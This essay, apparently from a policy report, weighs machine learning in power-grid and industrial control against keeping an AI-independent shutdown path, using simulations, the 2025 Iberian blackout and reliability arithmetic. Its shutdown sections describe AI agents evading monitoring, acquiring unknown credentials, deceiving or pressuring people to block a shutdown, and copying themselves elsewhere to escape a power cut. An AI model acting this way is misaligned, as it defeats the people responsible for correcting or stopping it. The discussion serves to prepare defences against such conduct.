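It ran on a simulated grid of 39 nodes and could disconnect customers at three of them. Its state, the information it receives at each step, consisted of seven numbers: the voltages at four nodes and the share of load still connected at the three it controlled. Its action was to disconnect between 0 and 20 percent of the original load at each of the three. The reward was

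reward = c₁ × (sum of voltage shortfalls) − c₂ × (load disconnected) − c₃ × (invalid actions)

A shortfall, which is zero or negative, measures how far a voltage is below a minimum that rises from 70 percent of normal just after the fault to 95 percent from 1.5 seconds on. A node at 85 percent one second after the fault, when the minimum is 90, adds −0.05. If any voltage is still below 95 percent after four seconds, the reward is −1,000. Disconnecting more customers raises the voltage but is itself penalized, and people decide how much weight each gets when they set c₁ and c₂.

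The training algorithm made small random changes to a neural network, simulated nine scenarios with each version, and moved the network towards the changes that earned the most reward. The scenarios combined three fault locations with three fault durations, one of which was zero (no fault).

The standard version failed on a fault from its training set. After a 0.15-second short circuit, three of the four voltages did not reach 90 percent within the required half second. Vu and colleagues then added a safety term to the reward. The algorithm doubled the term's weight whenever a simulation broke the safety limits, and halved it otherwise. The new version met the voltage standard for the same fault and for one at a location it had not trained on.

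The test covered only two faults and compared the two learned controllers with each other, not with ordinary relays. The safety term controls an average over the simulations, so it can't guarantee that the limits hold in every case.

Later tests were much larger. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) gives results based on PacifiCorp's models and data. Response time was about 20 percent better than with current industrial practice, and the amount of generation tripped improved by 70 percent. PNNL also states that the technology can cut the time for emergency action from minutes to seconds, presumably compared with human operators, since relays already act that fast.

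Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024) report the strongest result in *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*. On a synthetic model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 nodes, their controller disconnected 26 percent less load on average than existing rule-based control and did better in 99.7 percent of 56,000 scenarios.

The other 0.3 percent is 168 scenarios, and their severity matters more than the average. Suppose emergency load shedding disconnects 1,000 MW for an hour once in ten years. A 26 percent reduction then avoids 26 megawatt-hours of lost supply a year. A blackout that cuts off 25,000 MW for ten hours leaves 250,000 megawatt-hours undelivered. On these invented figures, the benefit disappears if the learned controller raises the yearly probability of such a blackout by about 1 in 9,600, and doubles if the controller lowers it by the same amount. A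 buyer should ask whether the controller disconnected slightly too many customers in those 168 scenarios or let the grid collapse.

A ban on AI in protection would give up this gain, but there are alternatives besides fixed thresholds. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly solves an optimisation problem for the next few moments and applies the result. This method adapts to the situation without training, but it needs an accurate model of the grid and a computer fast enough to finish in time.

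### Learning to switch lines

Reinforcement learning could also help with overloaded lines. Operators can relieve a line by changing how power flows around it, which usually costs little because it only involves operating switches. The difficulty is the number of options. In a substation where each component can connect to either of two conductors, the number of possible layouts is

N = 2^(lines + generators + loads − 1) − 2^(generators + loads) − 1

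A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 possible layouts. In larger grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000. Conventional optimisation usually can't find the best layout for a whole grid in time, so operators rely on experience.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built a standard test for learned controllers together with the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. The controller sees the output of each generator, the demand, and the status and loading of each line. Every five minutes it may switch a line, change the layout of a substation or, in another version, adjust generators. The reward combines three parts:

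reward = α × survival + β × spare line capacity − η × cost

The score is the share of a month that the simulated grid keeps running. The table shows the best average score among three common algorithms that switched lines and changed layouts. The last column adds a fixed rule that, while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity, either leaves the grid alone or restores the original layout.

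| Simulated grid | Learning alone | Learning plus a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with random line failures | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with random line failures and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

A score of 0.29 means the grid collapsed after about nine days on average. Real transmission grids have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The algorithms were standard ones trained for at most 48 hours, so specialised ones should do better. The learning algorithms were compared only with one another, not with human operators. Even so, adding a simple conventional rule improved the best score on all four grids and made control nearly perfect on the smallest.

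Newer work tries to narrow the choice of actions or check them. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) proposes intervening only when necessary and evaluating a small set of promising actions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adds a conventional filter that simulates each proposed action and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. On a 14-node grid in normal conditions, a plain learned controller lasted 164 of 200 steps on average, and one with the filter lasted 188. When Malik disconnected a line, the plain controller failed within about 50 steps on average, while a two-level controller with the filter lasted to the end.

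That stress test had only 20 runs. The filter that Malik describes as a guarantee checks only a short time ahead and depends on its model of the grid. An action can pass the check and still leave the grid with no safe option an hour later.

### Comparisons with simple rules

Learned controllers often look good because they are compared with a weak alternative. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025), a learned controller on a 118-node grid prevented collapse in 97.8 percent of simulated runs. Setting generators to random outputs succeeded in 51.7 percent, but running all of them at half power succeeded in 97.0 percent. With 1,000 runs each, a difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Learning's one advantage was that it worked on both grids in the study. On the 14-node grid, the learned controller succeeded in 95.5 percent of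 runs and half power in 85.6 percent, so an engineer using simple rules would have to find a suitable one for each grid.

Results are similar for voltage control on local networks. A conventional droop rule adjusts an inverter's reactive power in proportion to how far the voltage is from its target. In simulations for *PowerZooJax* (2026), the droop rule and the learned controllers all almost always kept voltages within limits under normal conditions. The best learned controllers wasted about 3 percent less power than the droop rule. Under unusually heavy load, they broke the voltage limits in 0.23 steps per run, compared with 0.33 for the droop rule and 0.93 with no control. A third learned controller, trained with an explicit penalty for violations, did worse than the droop rule, at 0.83.

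Reinforcement learning can also choose generator outputs that make the grid less prone to oscillate. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) shows voltage oscillations dying out faster than under a business-as-usual policy after a sudden 50 percent increase in load at one node. However, the researchers chose that policy because its damping was low, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

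### The Iberian blackout as a test

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years. A failure of conventional control on this scale should be a good case for ML. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, has published a detailed investigation by a panel of 49 experts.

Two episodes of oscillation came in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that the reactive power they absorbed was a constant share of their output:

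reactive power = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98 the share is about 20 percent, so the cut removed roughly 100 MVAr of absorption and pushed the voltage up further. At 12:32:57, the high voltage tripped a transformer near Granada, disconnecting 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. The voltage rose again and tripped more plants, removing 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW over the next two seconds. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid began to lose step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19.

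The panel found no single cause. The table lists its main findings and recommendations alongside an assessment of what ML could have added. Some of the findings and recommendations are given as summarised in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Cause | Conventional remedy | What ML could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants did not respond to voltage | Switch them to voltage control | Little; an ordinary feedback rule is enough |
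| Conventional plants controlled voltage less than required | Clearer rules, monitoring and penalties | Earlier detection, though comparing required and actual output also works |
| Staff switched reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand | Automatic switching | Advice to reconnect them sooner |
| Plants disconnected at voltages barely above the permitted range | Keep the grid below 420 kilovolts | Nothing |
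| Some plants' relays tripped too early | Check and correct the settings | Help with finding wrong settings |
| Operators could not see small solar systems disconnecting | Better data; equipment that tolerates high voltage | Estimates of the hidden generation |
| Countermeasures against oscillation raised the voltage | Better damping equipment and monitoring | Countermeasures with a smaller effect on voltage |

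In the last 38 seconds, only fast automatic equipment could have limited the voltage, and it did not have to be intelligent. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism of the blackout on a 2,000-node test grid. When plants ran at a fixed power factor, 16 of them tripped before the region separated from its neighbours, but none did when the same plants used conventional voltage control. The model differs from the real grid in several ways, including a slower rise in voltage, but the result agrees with the panel's recommendation.

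The necessary technology was already available. EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. According to Strategic Energy, Spain changed the relevant procedure on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) says the panel's solutions can be deployed with existing technology.

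A learned load-shedding controller might have made things worse. Spain's automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage. In Albustami and Taha's simulation, load shedding drove voltages at some plants to 31 percent above normal, and the remaining plants tripped. The reward that Vu and colleagues used counts only low voltages, and even their safety term allows voltages up to 50 percent above normal. Training a controller that way would not have taught it to avoid the high voltages that caused this blackout. Its developers could have included high voltages in the training only if they had expected the problem, and engineers writing fixed rules have the same difficulty.

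ML could have helped more in the half hour before the collapse. At 12:32, about 42 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was still disconnected, partly because operators had removed reactors when the oscillations lowered the voltage. A tool that calculated the risk of overvoltage trips might have led them to reconnect some of it. Albustami and Taha applied their screening method, which uses no ML, to the simulated grid before the voltage rise. In under four minutes, it flagged the coming cut in output as dangerous.

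The researchers designed this test knowing what had happened. The method flagged 46 of 74 possible events, so operators would still have had to decide which warnings to act on. Any tool, learned or conventional, would also have lacked data. Operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, according to pv magazine. Digital Substation reports that the grid also had too few fast sensors to reconstruct the oscillations fully afterwards.

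A ban on ML would therefore have made little difference in this blackout. Voltage control by renewable plants and automatic reactors would have helped far more than a learned controller, and all four bans allow both.

### A chemical plant under learned control

The strongest field evidence for closed-loop ML comes from outside the grid. In 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that reinforcement-learning software had controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it.

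Most industrial controllers use a simple rule known as PID:

valve setting = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

The error is the difference between a measurement, such as a liquid level, and its target. The rule works well when one valve mainly affects one measurement, but less well when a change made to save steam also affects product quality some time later. Yokogawa (2022) states that neither PID nor more advanced conventional control could manage the operations in this trial, so staff had been adjusting the valves by hand.

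The controller then ran the column for almost a year, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI*. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently in March 2023. Yokogawa reports that the controller eliminated products that failed to meet specifications and cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control.

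These large gains in efficiency and quality come from a real plant. The software also reduced the staff's workload, since nobody had to keep adjusting the valves. But the figures come from the company that sells the software, and the 40 percent saving is relative to manual valve control, so it doesn't show how much a newly designed conventional controller could have saved.

The trial provides less evidence about rare failures. Even a full year without a serious error is consistent with a true rate of up to three a year, by the 3/n rule. An error in a column that makes a chemical product may only spoil a batch, but a similar error in grid control could black out a region.

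The trial is also not evidence for using ML in protection. Adjusting a column's valves is a control function, separate from the alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown devices that chemical plants use to prevent accidents. Anyone who wants to repeat the trial should ask Yokogawa which of these protections stayed active, whether the learned controller could override any of them, and how often they acted. If they acted often, they were responsible for part of the plant's safety record.

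### Autonomous dispatch and operator workload

The results above for learned grid controllers all come from simulations, some using a real utility's models and data. They suggest that ML could improve reliability in emergencies, but the only field evidence comes from the chemical plant, where the gains were mainly in efficiency. Banning ML from closed-loop grid control would therefore mostly give up possible future benefits.

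Grid operators themselves have been looking at a more modest use. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, include staff from RTE and TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. They describe engineers who search for solutions to overloads by hand and test each one in a simulator. The assistant they propose would recommend actions and learn from the operator's response. Its value depends on the time available:

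last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes

Only a full ban would forbid an AI assistant that suggests options for the operator to approve. If a line will overheat at 14:20 and a gas plant needs 15 minutes to respond, the operator has to decide by 14:05. An assistant that finds a good option at 13:55 instead of 14:04 gives the operator ten minutes to check it instead of one, which is enough time for human approval to be a real safeguard.

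Control room operators plausibly need help. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) note that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. They also found that staff are traditionally reluctant to accept new tools, and that a tool has to let them take manual control when it fails. A utility can measure whether an assistant reduces errors by giving operators the same emergencies in a training simulator, with and without it.

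Reports of live autonomous dispatch, in China or elsewhere, could raise the estimate of how much reliability a closed-loop ban would lose. But "autonomous" may mean only automated, as with automatic generation control, which uses no ML. It is therefore important to establish whether a learned model makes the decisions and whether they take effect without approval. The operator should also publish how often staff or fixed limits overruled the model, and how the grid's performance under the model compared with its performance under the conventional software the model replaced, including on days with major failures.

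## Estimating what an AI-independent shutdown path is worth

A ban on AI in control and protection gives up some reliability for an AI-independent shutdown path, which is a way to disconnect AI systems and keep essential services running afterwards without using AI at any step. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely anyone is to need the path, how much more often it would work than the alternatives, and how much damage it would prevent. Engineers can test how well a path works with drills, but there is no track record from which to calculate how likely a society is to need it.

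### Disconnecting AI and living without it

An AI-independent shutdown path lets people disconnect an AI system, for example by opening the breakers that supply a data centre. It also lets them keep electricity and water running once the AI is off, however they switched it off.

A utility can have either benefit without the other. It might cut off a data centre within a minute and then struggle to balance its own grid, because its forecasts and alarm tools ran in that data centre. Or it might operate its grid well without AI while a dangerous model keeps running on a data centre's own generators.

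Infrastructure that can run without AI also makes AI easier to disconnect, because officials who don't expect a blackout will hesitate less. This matters for every kind of shutdown, including the most ordinary, in which a developer stops running a model.

### The premises of the case for exclusion

The argument for keeping AI out has four premises:

1. People may one day need to shut down AI systems that infrastructure relies on.
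2. Infrastructure run by AI could obstruct the shutdown or fail to survive it.
3. Keeping AI out of control and protection prevents this.
4. Cheaper measures do not.

The first is plausible, but the evidence doesn't yield a probability. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), cites signs from testing that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and that they have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about. Such behaviour could lead to a shutdown, but shutting down one company's model would affect a utility only if the utility used that model or something else that went off with it. The probability that matters here is therefore lower than the probability of any AI shutdown.

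The second premise combines two dangers. An AI system can obstruct a shutdown only if it has some control over switching or over the people who do it. It can make a shutdown unsurvivable just by being so useful that operators can no longer work without it. Few grids are in either position today, since most of their ML advises people, but that may be changing. *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms. Dragos sells security for such sites and doesn't say how many of these deployments exist.

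Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in December, go further and write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. They also point out that AI in turn depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. This mutual dependence could make recovery from a blackout harder. If a utility needs a tool in a data centre to restart the grid, and the data centre needs the grid, the utility must restart the grid before the data centre's backup power runs out.

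### The limits of cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the grid supply as the last of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control. The first five are detecting the problem, revoking the system's credentials and network access, shutting down the model, having the data centre's operator switch off the facility, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. Cutting the power is the most costly and least precise of the six, since it also affects everyone else who uses the site.

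Cutting the power may not work either. Data centres have backup power, and Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which on-site supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. If a system can move to other computers faster than officials can issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to stop it.

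A shutdown through legal channels would be slow too. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the power quickly. If the companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. The researchers think current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. According to the German broadcaster DW, the pending AI Kill Switch Act would have the AI company disable or throttle its own system, without a physical switch.

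These obstacles would all remain if every relay and controller on the grid were conventional. Excluding AI adds some assurance that the switching equipment will respond to commands, but crews can already open most large breakers by hand. Exclusion therefore does little to help disconnect an AI system, and most of its value has to come from keeping services running afterwards.

### Shared failures

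Engineers improve reliability by giving a system a backup. If a main system and its backup each fail 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Real backups do worse because of common-cause failures, in which one event disables both. A standard way to include these is to let q be the failure probability of each layer and β the share of failures that are common to both:

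both fail = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00009. Both layers then fail together about 6 times in 10,000, nearly six times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both layers fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 2 |
| 5 percent | 6 |
| 15 percent | 16 |
| 100 percent | 100 |

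At 5 percent, shared failures account for most of the total. Even if the backup were perfect in every other respect, both layers would fail together 5 times in 10,000.

Five percent is a reasonable figure for an example, but field data vary a lot. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the ranges in the safety standard IEC 61508 as 0.5 to 5 percent for programmable electronics and 1 to 10 percent for field equipment such as valves. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and estimated common-cause shares of 11 to 20 percent, depending on the equipment. The industry's handbook had assumed 5 to 7 percent. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had many.

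American nuclear plants seem to do better. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists successive estimates of how often a failure event in a pair of components involved both, ranging from 1.7 to 4.7 percent. Each of those events disables two components, so β is roughly 3 to 9 percent.

All these figures describe similar components, such as two valves of the same type. A learned controller and a conventional fallback have less in common, because they run different software and a flaw in the model's training can't affect fixed logic. But they may rely on the same voltage sensors, communication network and operators, and a failure in any of these can disable both.

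The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, involved a failure of this kind, without AI. Shortly after 14:14, an Ohio utility's alarm software stalled without giving any warning. The server it ran on failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over its programs, including the stalled one. The backup failed 13 minutes later. For more than an hour, operators thought the grid was healthier than it was, and the final collapse began soon after 16:00.

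Failure rates from maintenance records are a poor guide to how often both layers would fail against an opponent trying to disable them. Colgan and colleagues make this point about the steps that come before cutting the power. Those steps could fail because the developer is unwilling to act, because it is unable to, because the AI has turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring people, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Likewise, if an AI system can access a fallback's settings, β could be close to 100 percent, and the fallback would add almost nothing.

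This is the best argument for the third premise, since an AI system with no connection to the relays can't tamper with them from inside. It can still attack from outside, as a human hacker would. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, writes in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. A conventional controller with an internet connection and a weak password offers little protection against such attacks. Exclusion also leaves shared dependence in place wherever AI is used in the telephone network, the weather forecast or the software engineers use to calculate relay settings.

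A shutdown also differs from an ordinary failure because it is certain to remove the AI layer, leaving only the fallback. In the example above, the chance of losing supply after a shutdown would be 1 in 100, the failure rate of the fallback alone. The 6 in 10,000 figure applies only to normal operation.

### Cyberattacks and outages as evidence

No country has had to run its grid during a large AI shutdown, so the closest evidence comes from cyberattacks and software failures. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped workstations and overwrote the software in devices that linked the control rooms to substations, so staff could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and power was back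 within about six hours. The companies had to work with reduced automation for months afterwards.

A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv. Staff again restored it by hand, this time in a little over an hour.

Ukraine's recovery depended on breakers that worked without the computers and on enough people who knew how to operate them. The attack also left most of the country's grid alone, so there was a stable supply to reconnect to. An AI shutdown, by contrast, might simultaneously affect every utility that uses the same model. But officials could sometimes choose the hour, and a mild Sunday morning would be much easier than a December afternoon.

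Results in industry were more mixed. When ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, its smelters kept going with more manual work, but the division that makes shaped aluminium products initially fell to about half its normal output. Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from the American Gulf Coast to the East Coast, did worse in May 2021. Ransomware infected its business computers, and the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It ran one line under manual control for a limited time, but the main lines stayed shut for about five days. The pumps and valves still worked, but the company wasn't confident it could run the whole system safely when its computers might be compromised.

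The Ohio utility in 2003 had a fallback too. Its operators could have phoned neighbouring control rooms and substations and relied on their reports, and some callers did warn them. They didn't switch to this method because they didn't know their alarms had failed. Everyone would know about a deliberate AI shutdown, but the same problem would return if an AI tool degraded or gave false readings before anyone decided to turn it off.

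These incidents are well known, so they can't provide a success rate, but they show that a manual fallback can restore electricity within hours, though it may deliver only part of the normal service. They also suggest that a fallback is worth having for reasons unrelated to AI. The law firm Crowell reports in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* that on 7 April 2026 six American agencies confirmed Iranian attacks on internet-connected control devices in water, energy and government facilities. Some of the attacks disrupted operations.

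### Isolation as a cheaper measure

Governments have begun asking utilities to prepare to operate without outside help, mainly because of such attacks. In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner agencies, including the American CISA, published guidance on how to cut vital control systems off from all other networks and keep the service going. A fictional transmission company in the guidance does this in five steps. It first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then every connection to business systems, then the less important links to other utilities, and finally all remaining connections. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step.

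An operator that can do this can also survive the loss of any AI that runs outside its own network, including the forecasting services, cloud tools and LLM assistants that make up most of what utilities use now. This doesn't protect against the failure of a model inside the isolated network, where the operator needs a way to switch the model off and a conventional controller to take over. Which design to use for that is a separate question.

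Isolation also has drawbacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that isolated systems miss software updates and that staff will carry data in on removable media, which can introduce infections. In a crisis, operators would also compete for the same outside engineers, fuel and chemicals. Even so, the fourth premise looks weak for AI that only gives advice from outside, and stronger for AI that sits in the control path and has no tested substitute.

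### The break-even rule

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. Exclusion pays if

p × Δq × L > C

Here p is the chance in a given year that a shutdown affects AI that infrastructure relies on. Δq is the amount by which exclusion reduces the probability that services then fail. L is the loss if they fail, and C is the annual cost of exclusion, including the cost of any extra outages in ordinary years.

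As an example, take C = £30 million, about the yearly saving claimed for Britain's solar forecast. Let L be £10 billion. If each megawatt-hour that customers go without costs £6,000, that is a blackout of all Britain lasting between two and two and a half days. Finally, suppose that services would fail in 60 percent of shutdowns if the grid depended on AI and in 10 percent if it did not, so that Δq is 0.5. Then

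p > 30 million / (0.5 × 10 billion) = 0.006

Excluding AI is worthwhile if the chance of needing the AI-independent shutdown path is above 0.6 percent a year, or about once in 167 years. This threshold changes a lot when the other numbers change.

| Assumptions | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| C = £30 million, L = £10 billion, Δq = 0.5 | 0.6 percent a year |
| Same, but the grid already has a good fallback (Δq = 0.05) | 6 percent |
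| Same as the first row, but L = £100 billion | 0.06 percent |
| Same as the first row, but L = £1 billion | 6 percent |
| Same as the first row, but C = £300 million | 6 percent |
| Δq = 0.05 and L = £100 billion | 0.6 percent |

People who disagree about exclusion often disagree about Δq without saying so. Supporters compare a grid that has no AI with one that can't run without it, while opponents compare it with one that uses AI but can return to conventional control within minutes. If a grid with that fallback is available at a reasonable price, it is the right comparison, and Δq is small. C should be only the extra cost of exclusion over that grid.

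There are no recorded cases from which to estimate p. Suppose a country has used AI in its grid for five years and never had to shut it off. If the yearly chance were constant, it could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The chance probably isn't constant, because the models and the ways people use them keep changing. An expert who offers a figure for p is giving a judgement, and a decision-maker should ask for the reasons behind it.

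The rule remains usable because it depends only on whether p is above or below a threshold. It also works when advisers disagree. A regulator who gives 80 percent weight to advisers who put p at 0.1 percent, and 20 percent weight to others who put it at 5 percent, should use the weighted average of 1.08 percent. That is above the 0.6 percent threshold, even though most of the weight is on a figure well below it. Critics may object that this lets a small group with alarming estimates justify almost any precaution, but the same test applies to rival uses of the money. £30 million a year would also pay for tree cutting, spare transformers or more drills, and some of these may prevent more damage per pound.

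More familiar events can share the cost. Cloud outages, cyberattacks and bankrupt suppliers can all take AI tools away, and they happen often enough to count. With several kinds of event the rule becomes

p₁ × Δq₁ × L₁ + p₂ × Δq₂ × L₂ + … > C

Suppose a cloud outage that disables the grid's AI has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cost £100 million if services failed. With Δq at 0.5, protection against it is worth £5 million a year. Protection against an AI shutdown then has to be worth only the remaining £25 million, so the threshold for p falls from 0.6 to 0.5 percent. Operators should avoid crediting exclusion with benefits that isolation or a spare server would also provide.

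The same calculation can include the value of being able to disconnect an AI system. Suppose failing to stop a dangerous system would cause a loss of £100 billion, and exclusion raises the chance that cutting the power works by 2 percentage points. Exclusion is then worth £2 billion each time officials cut the power as a last resort. If they do this in only one shutdown out of ten, it adds £0.2 billion per shutdown to the £5 billion from keeping services running, and the first row's threshold barely changes. Someone who thinks a failed disconnection could cost many trillions will get a different answer, but will have to justify the 2-point estimate because the whole result depends on it.

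Timing also affects C. Pendleton and colleagues argue that remedies need to come now, before changing course becomes too difficult and expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison supports early action on dependence, but it doesn't show that exclusion is the right action. Pendleton and colleagues write about making AI in infrastructure resilient so that society can have its benefits. For a function that uses no AI yet, the yearly cost of staying that way is the benefits it forgoes. A function that has used AI for ten years would also have to replace equipment and retrain people.

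### Finding hidden dependencies

An operator can't know Δq without testing what happens when the AI is off, and that first requires finding all the AI in use. The method in the isolation guidance works well for this too. The operator lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, then records every connection to them, who owns it, what passes through it and how long the service can do without it. Easily overlooked connections in the guidance include shared login services, clock signals, data storage and security certificates.

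For AI, the list would have to include suppliers, such as weather services, contractors that use a model to schedule repair crews, and the maker of a cybersecurity product that controls which engineers can log in. This last supplier is easy to miss, but if its product fails and blocks everyone, staff could be locked out of even a conventional control system.

The operator also has to decide what counts as keeping the service running, because almost any drill can pass without a defined target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells operators to identify critical customers and set a target for them, in megawatts or gallons of water a day. A water company might aim for full pressure at hospitals and a reduced supply elsewhere.

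### Drills with the AI off

Next, the operator switches off all its AI tools at once and runs without them. Testing one tool at a time is safer but can give a false result. Suppose staff manage without the AI forecast on Monday because the AI alarm assistant warns them when reserve is getting low, and manage without the assistant on Tuesday because the forecast is good. They pass both tests but may still fail when both tools are off. The isolation guidance recommends periodically testing all vital systems because testing only some can miss dependencies. An operator can work up to a full test, first in a training simulator and then on a quiet day.

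During the test, someone should time the return to safe manual control, from the moment the AI is switched off until staff have held every important measurement within its limits for an agreed period. The return has to take less time than is available. A water company might need two hours to take over its pumps by hand. Eight hours of water in its reservoir would leave a comfortable margin, but on a hot day the reservoir may hold only three hours' worth, and a single mistake could use up the spare hour.

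For functions too fast for a person to perform, "manual" operation means that conventional controllers do the work while people supervise. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, accept fully automated AI for such tasks if designers build in safety limits and a fallback. A drill should confirm that the conventional controller takes over and that its settings suit the present grid.

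Some AI safety writers propose that an institution should be able to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week. For a chemical plant, the proposal includes written triggers for switching the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data or controls that start to oscillate. The operator at the console would have the authority to switch it off without waiting for a specialist team. One suggested target is stable manual operation within 30 minutes. When the AI is switched back on, it would at first only give advice while people kept running the plant, so that they could compare its choices with their own.

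Three days includes several shift changes, three evening demand peaks and three rounds of day-ahead planning. A one-hour drill would miss all of these, because the last AI forecast would still be good. But 72 hours is a round number, and some losses take longer to appear. Missing a repair that a prediction tool would have scheduled may not matter for weeks. CISA's planning initiative, CI Fortify, asks operators to prepare for weeks or months of isolation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The initiative assumes that telecommunications, the internet and suppliers can't be trusted and that attackers are already inside the control network.

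A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown path is reliable. By the 3/n rule, after 30 independent drills without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An operator who drills every month would need two and a half years to run that many. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years. Ten similar utilities could pool their results and reach 300 in two and a half years, but drills that share a flaw, such as always taking place in mild weather, aren't independent.

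Still, this limit is useful in the break-even rule. If an operator that uses AI passes 30 realistic drills, its services probably fail in fewer than 10 percent of shutdowns, so Δq, the reduction from excluding AI, is at most about 0.1. With C at £30 million and L at £10 billion, p then has to exceed 3 percent a year, five times the earlier threshold. After 300 successful drills, it would have to exceed 30 percent. Failed drills raise the limit on Δq and lower the threshold. An operator that won't run any drills gives a regulator no reason to assume a small Δq.

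A grid that never uses AI has an advantage here, because every day of normal service tests running without it and keeps staff in practice. Drills on a grid that does use AI cost money and may cause the outage they are meant to prevent. Managers will also be tempted to postpone them when the system is under strain, which is when the results would be most informative.

### Loss of skill

Staff who rarely work without AI may get worse at doing so, so a fallback that passed its tests five years ago might fail today. There is little direct evidence of this from control rooms, and the closest studies come from aviation and medicine.

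Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls were mostly intact, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next step and noticing that an instrument had failed. This suggests that control room operators may remember how to open a breaker but be slower to work out which one to open.

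Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared different patients in two periods, so something else may have caused part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, in doctors with long experience of working unaided.

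Neither study shows how fast a grid operator's skills fade, or how much practice would preserve them. A utility could find out by giving operators the same simulated emergency without AI at different times after their last practice, and comparing their errors and response times. The test should include some operators who have never worked without AI, since they will eventually be the whole staff.

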